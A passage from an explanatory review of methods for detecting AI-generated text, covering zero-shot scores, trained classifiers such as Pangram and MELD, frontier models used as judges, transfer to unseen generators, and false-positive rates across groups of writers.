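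Zero-shot detection of text from an unknown generator depends on the scoring model resembling that generator. Language models resemble one another because they learn from much of the same text. Recall falls when the resemblance is weak. Binoculars missed much of ChatGPT's output in languages such as Urdu, probably because Falcon, which it uses for scoring, was poor at those languages and so predicted even fluent text poorly. The FPR stayed low because Falcon also predicted human text in those languages poorly.

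The best scoring model isn't necessarily the largest or most capable. Mitchell and colleagues got better results across unfamiliar generators with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo than with the larger GPT-J. Companies with proprietary models often reveal only some of the probabilities, and *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the rest so that Fast-DetectGPT can use those models to score text. Researchers have also moved to newer open models. *SPADE* (2026) runs both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Changing the scoring model shifts the scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the false positive rate it was chosen for.

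A program that generates text can adjust the model's probabilities before choosing each word. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely words even more likely, and the program can also exclude the least likely words. Both changes make the text more predictable and generally easier to detect. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words appear more often, and the text can become more surprising than human writing.

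Changing the sampling settings can reverse the ranking of human and machine text. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), this change alone took the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.99 to 0.002, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.17. Binoculars then ranked almost every pair of texts the wrong way round, so its scores still separated the two kinds well. The study suggests adding a second threshold to flag very high scores, but that would also put unusual human writing at risk of being flagged. Random strings of tokens, which no generator would normally produce, average about 1.35 on Binoculars, compared with about 1 for human text.

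Other measures of predictability seem less sensitive to temperature. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, which uses how surprise varies through a text, kept an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.6. But even its best result is well below what Binoculars achieves on ordinary output.

Newer generators can weaken these scores too, even at ordinary settings, and accuracy can vary from one release of a model to the next.

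### How these detectors score in 2026

These detectors have been less accurate on harder tests than in early evaluations. *WaveDetect* compared detectors on part of the RAID benchmark, which mixes 11 generators, several sampling methods and texts altered to mislead detectors. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.84 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.77. At a 0.1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 36% of machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.4%.

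New generators can't explain this, because RAID's range from GPT-2 to the 2023 version of GPT-4. Binoculars caught only 48% of the ChatGPT text, whereas the original claim was over 90% at a false positive rate one-tenth as high. The altered texts and varied sampling probably account for much of the gap. Fast-DetectGPT's near-total failure may be due to a few human texts with extreme scores, as in the earlier legal boilerplate example. Perrone and Romano reported 91% recall on unaltered text from small open models, but they allowed ten times as many false positives.

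Anand and colleagues also found Fast-DetectGPT unreliable. It was the only detector in their comparison that did not flag text from post-trained models more often than text from base models, and it had a higher false positive rate on human text than the others. They judged Binoculars less reliable than the strongest detectors they tried.

Researchers still propose new zero-shot scores. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity changes, on the theory that shuffling disrupts machine text more. Its average FPR on RAID was 0.1%, about a fifth of Binoculars' and a seventeenth of Fast-DetectGPT's, but an FPR means little without the corresponding recall. Another 2026 method, NTS, which *SPADE* tests, uses the difference between a text's scores at a high and a low temperature.

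Some newer detectors use how predictability varies within a text, where older scores take only an average. When Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 60 features, the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence was among the most useful, because human sentences varied more. *WaveDetect* treats the sequence of word probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording, and trains a neural network to recognise patterns in it. Trained on RAID's full range of sampling methods and alterations, it caught 55% of machine texts at a 0.1% FPR, well above Binoculars. A version trained without that variety caught 8%, well below Binoculars, so most of the gain seems to come from the training examples.

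## Training a classifier on human and machine text

A trained detector learns from labelled examples of human and machine text instead of relying on a fixed measure such as perplexity, so most of the work in building one is choosing the examples. Pangram Labs has published an unusual amount about how it chooses them for its Pangram detector. Emi and Spero (2024) describe the original method in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They collected human texts, generated a similar machine text for each one they used, and trained a classifier on both. Then they looked for human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged, added those to the training data and trained it again.

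### Human texts and their mirrors

Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, because text from after ChatGPT's release could include machine writing mislabelled as human. The collection included 15 million reviews and 7 million books but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, even though checking student essays is one of the main uses of detectors.

Emi and Spero generated the machine half of the training data with "mirror prompts", each based on a human text. Without this matching, the machine texts could differ from the human ones in topic, length and level of sophistication, and a classifier could learn those differences instead of learning how models write. For a review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the star rating and the approximate word count of a real review. For an essay, it gives the length of the human essay and a title that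 a model has suggested for it. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which brings the machine text closer to the human author's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart.

### How shortcuts get in

A shortcut is a feature that separates the two kinds of text in the training data but not in the setting where people use the detector. The strength of the evidence that any feature provides depends on the ratio

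P(feature | machine) / P(feature | human)

Suppose 60% of the machine reviews in a training set are longer than 200 words, compared with 6% of the human ones. Long reviews are then 10 times as common among the machine reviews, so a classifier can identify many of them by length alone, and it will later flag people who write long reviews. If each machine review is matched in length to a human one, the ratio is about 1 and length doesn't help the classifier. The same reasoning applies to topic and formatting. But matching removes only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, and generators don't always produce text of the requested length.

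Models also leave obvious giveaways, such as a title on the first line or an opening like "Sure, here is an essay". A classifier trained on these might learn little else. Emi and Spero told the generators to leave them out and filtered the output for common ones that remained. In their test set, they also removed emojis and standardised quotation marks and spacing.

Fixing one shortcut can create another, as the research group Epoch AI found when it prepared a test of three commercial detectors in July 2026. GPT-5.5 tended to write about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch cut its passages short at the end of a sentence. This left only the GPT-5.5 passages ending mid-thought, so Epoch removed the last sentences of other passages too. A classifier trained on the texts before this second change could have learned to treat an abrupt ending as a sign of machine text.

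With these precautions, the detectors still did well on text that models had written from a basic prompt. Pangram 3.3.2 missed none of 297 such passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. So these detectors don't seem to depend on headings or length.

The detectors missed machine text much more often when the generators were given five passages by a particular author and prompted to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitation changes the style, which is the evidence a good detector is supposed to use, so no amount of care with the training data would eliminate this problem.

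### Fine-tuning and hard negatives

Training usually starts from an existing language model, which already represents a good deal about meaning and style. The developer adds an output layer that turns this representation into a number p between 0 and 1, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. This is called fine-tuning. A standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

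loss = −ln p for a machine text

loss = −ln(1 − p) for a human text

A human text with p = 0.01 has a loss of 0.01, while one with p = 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. Training makes smaller adjustments when the loss is smaller, so texts that the classifier already gets right barely change it.

Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per genre and did not rise above 98% even with a million examples in total. They think this is because most human and machine texts are trivially easy to tell apart, so a random sample contains few examples that the classifier can still learn from. Generating mirrors for all 28 million documents would also have been far too expensive.

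Their solution is hard-negative mining, where a hard negative is a human text that the classifier wrongly flags. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on about 40,000 examples per genre.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human text and pick up to 10,000 false positives from each genre.
3. Generate a mirror for each false positive, and add both texts to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

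Suppose the classifier keeps flagging stiff, formal product reviews written by people. If the developer added only those reviews in step 3, without their machine-written mirrors, the classifier could learn that stiff reviews are always human and start missing machine-written ones. With the mirrors included, it has to learn a finer distinction.

On human texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, mining lowered the FPR from 2.29% to 0.02%. On Wikipedia articles, it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These texts came from the same sources as the training pool, so the figures measure performance on familiar genres. Email is a better test of generalisation because the training data included none. Mining lowered the FPR on email from 6.60% to either 0.00% or 0.8%, as their technical report gives different figures in two places.

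This before-and-after comparison covers only false positives, which a classifier can reduce simply by flagging fewer documents. That doesn't seem to fully explain the reduction, since the finished detector correctly classified 99% of the 1,976 documents in the company's own benchmark, which included text from eight generators.

### What changed by 2026

Pangram has kept hard-negative mining, at least up to the version Epoch tested, but much else has changed. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. According to the company's documentation, as summarised in *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), the developers fine-tuned an open-weight language model of the kind that normally generates text and gave it four output layers instead of one. The first estimates how much AI was involved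 in a passage, the second labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and the third checks for passages of mixed origin. The fourth checks for signs that someone has used a tool to disguise machine text, but it does not affect the main verdict.

In the *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. According to Utomo, these rates are based on 41 false flags among a million human-written English web documents and 1,766 misses among about 520,000 texts from 26 generators.

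The Pangram 4 report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which doesn't fit with these error rates. Since recall never falls as the threshold loosens, a detector with 99.66% recall at an FPR of 0.0041% must have an AUROC of at least

0.9966 × (1 − 0.000041) ≈ 0.9966

which is more than 0.9916. The AUROC must therefore describe a different test set or a different score from the one behind the verdicts. Harder test data would be the likeliest explanation.

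An error rate this low is difficult for outsiders to check. If a detector flags none of n independent human texts, we can be 95% confident that its true FPR is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Confirming a rate of 0.0041% would therefore take about 73,000 human texts without a single flag. Utomo wrote in August that no outside group had yet tested Pangram 4, and Epoch's 495 passages could establish only that the previous version's rate was below about 0.6%.

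Formatting remains a weak point for Pangram 4.1, the next release. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the company warns in its documentation that extracting text from a PDF can introduce artefacts, and it excludes reference lists and AI translations from the detector's intended scope. Retraining can also increase one kind of error while reducing others. Pangram reported that version 3.3 had fewer false positives overall than the previous version, but slightly more on human text translated with Google Translate.

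### MELD: a separate test for each family of generators

Pangram's 2024 classifier treated all machine text as one class. A detector trained that way can do well on average and still miss much of the output of a rare generator, because that generator's few texts hardly affect the average loss. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the 78 generators in its training data into seven families, such as GPT or Llama, and trains one test per family to tell that family's texts from human writing.

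MELD uses an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. For each token, it produces 48 numbers, which act as coordinates in a "style space". Training places eight human anchors in this space, since people write in many different ways, and one centre for each family of generators. The score of a token at position z for family g is

s_g(z) = α × (minₖ ‖z − hₖ‖² − ‖z − c_g‖²) + b_g

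where hₖ are the human anchors, c_g is the family's centre, and α and b_g are numbers that the model learns. Leaving b_g aside, the score is positive if the token is closer to the family's centre than to any human anchor. If the squared distance is 2 to the GPT centre and 5 to the nearest human anchor, for example, and α is 1, the token's GPT score is 3.

MELD then combines each token's seven family scores into one, which depends mostly on the highest. The document's score is the average over the quarter of its tokens that look most machine-like, so a long human essay with one machine-written section can still get a high score. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the evidence from that section.

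With more descriptive labels than the original, the training loss is

L = L_family + 0.15 × L_task + 0.15 × L_attribution + 0.10 × L_format

The first term does most of the work. It is the average cross-entropy loss over the seven tests, and within each test human and machine texts have equal weight:

L_family = (1/7) × Σ_g ½ × (mean loss on family g + mean loss on human text)

A family with a thousand texts therefore counts as much as one with a million. The task term trains MELD to recognise the generator's task, such as writing from scratch, polishing or summarising, and the attribution term trains it to name the family. For the format term, MELD scores two differently formatted versions of the same text, and the loss increases with the difference between the scores.

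Li and colleagues also worked hard to match the human and machine text. Their 10.3 million training examples draw on a collection of nearly 1.5 million pairs of scientific passages. The human passage in each pair comes from a paper with no version from 2021 or later. The machine passage is a rewrite by one of four open-weight models, which had to stay within length limits and keep all the equations and citations. MELD also strips out markup and invisible characters and standardises spacing before scoring text, so it can't use these features to tell human and machine text apart.

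On the RAID benchmark, including its altered texts, MELD caught 99.2% of machine texts at a 1% FPR. The best commercial detector on the public leaderboard, from Grammarly, caught 98.2%. RAID's generators are old, so Li and colleagues built another test from four newer models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. MELD caught 99.7% of their texts at a 1% FPR. On this test, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.71 and Binoculars had 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. MELD also caught 98% of the texts from two DeepSeek models at the same FPR, though its training data contained no DeepSeek text.

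A user should expect somewhat worse results than those in the comparisons between detectors, because Li and colleagues set each threshold there using the human texts in that test, which guarantees an FPR of 1%. With its stored threshold, which was also meant to give 1%, MELD flagged 1.6% of human texts in the validation data and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. The scoring rule may contribute to the higher rate on short texts, since the top quarter of a short text is only a few dozen tokens and a couple of machine-like phrases could decide the result.

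MELD wasn't strong on every benchmark either. Its AUROC was only 0.775 on M4GT, an older benchmark. The next-best detector scored 0.769, so the benchmark itself may be hard.

It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much the family-by-family design helps, because the competing detectors also had different training data. ModernBERT-Detect, which uses a similar encoder, nearly matched MELD on the newer generators (AUROC 0.997 against 0.999) but was far behind on another benchmark, DetectRL (0.879 against 0.998).

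### Asking a frontier model

A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector when shown a text and asked who wrote it. Until recently this worked badly. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs measured accuracies on 100 examples of 71% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. By early 2026, GPT and Claude models scored above 90%.

In December 2026, Desai and colleagues ran a broader test of whether language models can recognise AI-written prose. They gave 72 models the same prompt and one document at a time, with no tools or reference texts. The prompt asked for a list of observations with supporting quotations, then the reasoning, then an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much of the prose came from AI. They counted a document as flagged if the estimate was 0.5 or more. All 72 models judged a sample of 860 documents, and ten of them judged the full collection of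 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, which included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

On the full collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. By the rule of three, Pangram's result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, so it neither contradicts nor confirms the company's much lower figure. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts from this count. They also excluded some web pages that seemed to contain later machine-written additions, since people might not have written all of the text. The false positive rates therefore apply to clean English text.

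One of the study's authors, Bradley Emi, co-founded Pangram, and the company contributed free credits. The main finding does not favour Pangram, since general-purpose models matched its specialised product. Some of them are also cheaper. At standard prices, judging 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $93 with Gemini 4 Carbon and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

On the 860-document sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These averages include human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which are harder to judge. Accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94 across 61 models). Weaker models can produce many false positives. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is cheap and widely available, flagged 14% of the fully human documents.

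As far as is known, nobody trained these models specifically as detectors, so it isn't obvious where the ability comes from. Desai and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from exposure to machine-generated text. They cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated, so newer models have probably been trained on a great deal of it.

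The 24 datasets are public, so a model might have seen the test documents during training and remembered them. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memory explains little of the result. They also cite a September 2026 evaluation by the company Vals AI, which used private writing samples and found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

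Dates in a text are another possible shortcut, because a document that mentions only events before 2022 is more likely to be human. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text was older than language models. Its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it made this argument about human texts that a model had rewritten. But the dates rarely decided the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of each leading model's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

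The results were weaker on 1,000 news articles published after all the models in the study had been released. Nobody knew for certain who or what had written these articles, so Desai and colleagues used Pangram's classifications as the reference. The frontier models matched Pangram's classification on 93% to 98% of the articles and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Gemini 4 Carbon was at the low end, flagging about four of 812 articles, but that is still roughly 50 times its rate on the benchmark texts.

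Those flags could be false alarms, or they could be machine-written articles that Pangram missed, perhaps from newer generators. Measuring agreement with Pangram can't distinguish the two, and it would also hide any mistakes that both detectors make. A proper test would need recent articles whose authors wrote them under observation or kept a record of their drafts. Such articles are much harder to collect than text from before 2022.

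## Detecting text from models the detector has not seen

A detector learns from text written by models that existed when its developers collected the training data, but people soon start using newer ones. To measure the effect, researchers train a detector on text from some generators and test it on text from others. They usually report recall for each generator at a 1% false positive rate. If the human texts in training and testing come from the same source, the false positive rate should hardly change, so a drop in recall must come from the new generator.

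Some studies report accuracy instead, which is harder to interpret. When half the test texts are human,

accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − FPR)

so a detector with 70% accuracy and a 1% FPR would catch only 41% of machine texts.

### Early evidence

*An Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors Across Multiple Domains and Models*, a workshop paper by Tufts, Zhao and Li on their 2024 experiments, reports 0% recall at a 1% false positive rate in the worst settings tested. The text came from unfamiliar genres as well as unfamiliar generators, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a new generator.

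The RAID benchmark (Dugan et al., 2024) contains more than 6 million texts and records the generator, genre and sampling settings behind each machine text, so researchers can vary one of these at a time. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) used RAID to train small classifiers, each on a single generator. The table gives the classifiers' recall on four generators.

| Trained on | GPT-2 | MPT | Llama-chat | MPT-chat |
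|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 74% | 78% |
| MPT | 85% | 99% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 100% | 90% |
| MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 97% | 100% |

GPT-2 and MPT are base models, while Llama-chat and MPT-chat have had post-training. Detectors transferred well between the two base models and between the two chat models, but poorly between base and chat models. The classifier trained on MPT caught 85% of GPT-2's texts but only 42% of those from MPT-chat, which is MPT after post-training. This fits the evidence that post-training creates much of a model's style.

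These classifiers used a default threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged between 3% and 12% of human texts. With a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only 1%, they would probably have detected even less of the text from unfamiliar generators.

### From one release to the next

RAID's generators are old, and people who use detectors care more about how well a detector works after a company replaces one model with the next. David (2026) tested this in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, using four OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025 and four Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025. Both companies' models wrote scientific text and stories, and the OpenAI models also wrote news. David compared Binoculars with small trained classifiers at a 1% false positive rate.

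Binoculars detected 62% of GPT-3.5's academic texts but 0%, to the nearest percent, of those from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Its AUROC on those three models was still between 0.80 and 0.93. Recall was higher on stories, at 99% for GPT-3.5 and between 27% and 40% for the newer OpenAI models. For Anthropic's models, recall fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet on academic texts, but only from 94% to 81% on stories.

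David suggests that newer models write text that is statistically closer to human writing. That may be true of predictability, which Binoculars measures, but the texts still differ from human writing in other ways. A classifier trained on examples from the OpenAI model being tested caught at least 97% of that model's texts in every genre. Binoculars also scores text with Falcon, a 2023 model that probably resembles GPT-3.5 more than it resembles later models. Fast-DetectGPT has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues found that its AUROC on abstracts by GPT-5.5 was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

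Trained classifiers had trouble detecting text from generators they had not seen. This table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for classifiers that David trained on one OpenAI model and tested on all four.

| Trained on | GPT-3.5 texts | GPT-4o texts | GPT-4.1 texts | o4-mini texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
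| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-3.5 would have seemed reliable when GPT-4o came out, because it caught 92% of the new model's texts, but it missed nearly four in five texts from the model two releases later. Among OpenAI models, detectors trained on the newest model worked better on older models than detectors trained on older models worked on the newest. This wasn't true of Anthropic's models. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

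How well a detector transfers from one generator to another seems to depend on how similar the two are. Ren and colleagues measured similarity by training a simple classifier to tell the output of each pair of generators apart. The more mistakes it made on a pair, the better AI-text detectors transferred between the two, with a correlation of 0.755 across pairs of five recent models. Detectors also transferred better among Google's Gemini models than between companies. With so few pairs the correlation is only suggestive, but it would explain why detectors work much better on some new models than on others.

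### Changes in prompt and genre

The same generator can also write differently when the prompt changes. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, varied the prompt, the generator and the genre separately. They collected 12,000 human texts, split equally among paper abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open-weight models wrote a counterpart to each text under six kinds of prompt, which gave 504,000 machine texts. The simplest prompt gave basic information such as a title and a length. Some of the others added three human examples or had the model criticise and revise its own draft.

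Xia and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 168 combinations of prompt, generator and genre, with each of two encoders. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test texts came from the same combination as the training texts. When only the prompt changed, accuracy fell most with the prompt that included three human examples, to between 80% and 89%. When only the generator changed, classifiers trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama.

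Changing the genre reduced accuracy the most. Classifiers trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many of those errors may have been false alarms, since a classifier that Ren and colleagues trained on RAID's abstracts flagged 87% of human-written news articles as machine-generated.

Xia and colleagues then asked whether grammar and vocabulary could explain these drops. For each of 80 features, such as the frequency of passive verbs, they calculated the gap between human and machine text:

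gap = frequency in human text − frequency in machine text

and then how much that gap changed between training and testing:

shift = gap in training data − gap in test data

As an invented example, suppose that people use the passive for 30% of their verbs in abstracts and a model uses it for 15%, while in reviews the figures are 8% and 7%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 1, a shift of 14 points. A classifier that learned to treat passives as a sign of human writing would lose most of that evidence on reviews.

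The correlations between these shifts and accuracy were moderate at best. When the generator changed, the strongest correlation was 0.42 (for past-tense verbs) in classifiers built on the DeBERTa encoder and 0.39 (for the pronoun "it") in those built on RoBERTa. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. When the genre changed, no feature correlated significantly with accuracy after Xia and colleagues corrected for testing many features.

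Some individual settings gave much higher correlations. On reviews generated by Llama, for example, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy across prompts. But each setting has only 36 accuracy values, and the best of 80 features will often look predictive by chance.

This measure may also miss some effects, because the shift changes sign when the training and test data swap places. If a difference in passives hurt transfer equally in both directions, accuracy would be the same for a shift of +14 and a shift of −14, and the correlation would be zero. So a weak correlation here doesn't rule out an important feature, but it does suggest that no simple list of grammatical features will predict where a detector fails.

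### Removing the generator's quirks

One response is to discourage a detector from relying on the habits of particular generators in the first place. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, use an encoder that turns each text into a list of numbers and feeds it to two branches. The detection branch has to tell human from machine text, and the generator branch has to identify the generator. The hope is that the generator branch will absorb features peculiar to one model, leaving the detection branch with features that machine texts share. Training works as follows:

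1. **Compress.** Each branch produces a range of possible outputs instead of a single one, and training samples from that range. A penalty discourages the branch from keeping information that doesn't help with its task.
2. **Disturb.** Training alters the detection branch's output for one text using statistics from the generator branch's output for another. A classifier must still give the right answer, so it can't depend too heavily on generator-specific patterns. The generator branch gets the same treatment in reverse.
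3. **Separate.** Training freezes the classifiers attached to the two branches and adjusts the branches themselves. Each classifier should succeed with the output of its own branch and fail with the output of the other.

The compression step uses an idea called the information bottleneck. If x is the text, y the correct label and z the branch's output, the goal is to minimise

−I(z; y) + β × I(x; z)

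where I is the amount of information two quantities share. The first term rewards output that predicts the label, and the second penalises output that retains too much about the text. The number β sets the balance between them.

Pu and colleagues tested the method on 20 generators from seven families, each time training on six families and testing on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 68.9% on Google's FLAN-T5 models to 97.2% on the research group EleutherAI's models. An ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, BERT, scored 60.9% and 96.7% on those two families. The method therefore helped most on FLAN-T5, the hardest family, but accuracy there was still poor. A detector with 68.9% accuracy and a 1% false positive rate would catch only 39% of machine texts. Compression contributed more than any other step, adding 3.2 of the 8 points gained on FLAN-T5.

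All of these generators are old by 2026 standards, with GPT-3.5 among the newest. The method may work less well on current models, or it may work better because many of them are now trained on one another's output.

In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 texts but raised the number of generator families in it from two to five. Accuracy on unseen OPT models from Meta rose from 73.1% to 83.2%, and accuracy on FLAN-T5 rose from 54.7% to 64.5%. The ordinary BERT classifier also improved, by 5 to 7 points. The experiment shows that variety helps, but it doesn't support their conclusion that variety matters more than volume, because they held the volume fixed.

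### Learning from the texts that arrive

Ren and colleagues instead let the detector keep learning after release. This method, called test-time adaptation, relies on the tendency of texts from the same new model to resemble one another. A single essay from an unfamiliar model may look human, but a batch of a few hundred forms a group that differs from known human writing, even if none are labelled.

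The main version needs a set of known human texts and a batch of unlabelled ones. It repeats these steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the unlabelled batch, so that a high score means "human".
2. Estimate α, the share of the batch that is human.
3. Set aside the highest-scoring fraction α of the batch as probably human, treat the rest as machine text, and retrain.

The estimate in step 2 assumes that only human texts get the very highest scores. For a high enough cutoff c,

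α ≈ (share of the batch scoring above c) / (share of known human texts scoring above c)

For example, if 20% of the known human texts score above 0.95 and 8% of the batch does, then about 40% of the batch is human. The classifier treats the other 60% as machine text in the next round, and it gets better at recognising machine text as the rounds continue.

Ren and colleagues tested this on single sentences from scientific abstracts, using five generators that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An ordinary classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The adapted detectors did about as well on each generator as a classifier trained on labelled examples from that generator. On the four RAID generators, the adapted detectors' recall was 97% to 99%, whereas the ordinary classifiers' recall had fallen as low as 41%.

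These are large improvements, but the test conditions were favourable. Half the sentences in each unlabelled batch were machine-written, and the batches drew on hundreds of abstracts. Other tests in the study suggest that a fairly small amount of machine text is enough, but a teacher with 30 essays, two of them from a new model, would have very little. A company that receives thousands of texts a day is much better placed to use the method.

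The method also assumes that the human texts in the batch resemble the known human texts. If a new group of writers starts using the service, the classifier could mistake their shared style for that of a new model. Because the detector learns from the batch, the result for one person's essay may depend on what other people submitted, which would be hard to explain in a misconduct hearing.

### Why commercial detectors do better

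The academic results are hard to square with Epoch AI's test, in which commercial detectors caught nearly everything that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt. (An earlier audit by Jabarian and Imas had also found low error rates for Pangram.)

Frequent retraining is one likely reason. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and soon afterwards Ren and colleagues had it write versions of 100 human-written abstracts. Pangram 3.2 classified only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. After Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May, its recall on GPT-5.4 abstracts rose sharply. Ren and colleagues presume the company had added suitable examples to its training data.

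This is the most direct evidence that a commercial detector can miss a new model until its next update, but it is a single case. Pangram reported 99.5% recall on GPT-5.4 at about the same time. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts or the unusual prompt could explain the difference. The prompt had the model summarise a human abstract and then write a new one from the summary, which is less like ordinary use than asking for an essay on a topic.

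More varied training data probably also helps. MELD, for example, did well on DeepSeek's models without having trained on their output. The evidence from David is less encouraging, since a detector trained on text from both OpenAI and Anthropic models had a lower average recall, at a 0.1% FPR, than detectors trained on text from one company's models. But the results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The combined detector caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts in three runs, so the averages are weak evidence about whether combining the companies' texts did any harm.

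Retraining and large labelled datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models could match Pangram without any known training as detectors.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words, while David cut texts to at most 256 tokens and Ren and colleagues mostly used single sentences. More importantly, outsiders don't know which models' text a commercial detector was trained on. If the companies had already trained their detectors on text from the three models in Epoch AI's test, the near-perfect results are unsurprising, because even David's small classifiers caught at least 95% of texts from models included in their training. Epoch AI's test shows that these companies were keeping up with current models in June 2026, but not how well their detectors would work on models released later.

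Keeping up with new generators doesn't solve the problem of new prompts. In Epoch AI's test, most of the misses came from passages that imitated a particular author, and the miss rate was highest for imitations of scientific writing:

| Detector | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% |

The pattern makes sense because human and machine styles are already closer in scientific prose, so a model has less to change when imitating human writing. It also agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding that prompts containing human examples cause detectors the most trouble.

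Pangram's miss rate also varied by generator. It missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, compared with 12% of Claude's and 15% of GPT-5.5's, although each figure is based on only 33 passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

### Deliberate rewriting

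Recall falls much further when somebody rewrites machine text to avoid detection. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Pangram's recall was 96% on ordinary machine-written abstracts and 27% on rewritten ones. Their own classifier, retrained on earlier rewritten texts, caught 49% of sentences from a new round of rewriting. Test-time adaptation kept recall above 90% when the unlabelled batch included texts rewritten in the same way, but the adapted detector also failed when the batch did not include them.

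## False alarms across genres, languages and groups of writers

A detector's false-positive rate can change with the kind of human text it checks, so a reported rate of 1% means little unless we know which texts the tester used.

### Why a threshold fails on a new population

Suppose a developer sets a detector's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of human texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If another group of writers has scores with the same spread but an average one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their average, and the detector flags 9% of their texts.

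A stricter threshold lowers both groups' false alarm rates but increases the ratio between them. If the developer lowers the original group's rate to 0.1%, the higher-scoring group's rate falls to 1.8%, and the ratio rises from 9 to 18.

The overall rate is a weighted average over groups:

FPR = Σ w_g × FPR_g

where w_g is the share of human texts that come from group g. A small group with a high rate barely affects the average, so a tester who looks only at the average may never notice it.

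A classifier can rank texts perfectly and still raise false alarms. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, built a classifier for Russian texts whose only input was each text's source. In the typical test on unfamiliar sources, it ranked every machine text above every human one, for an AUROC of 1.0, but with the threshold at 0.5 it also flagged every human text.

### Text from before ChatGPT

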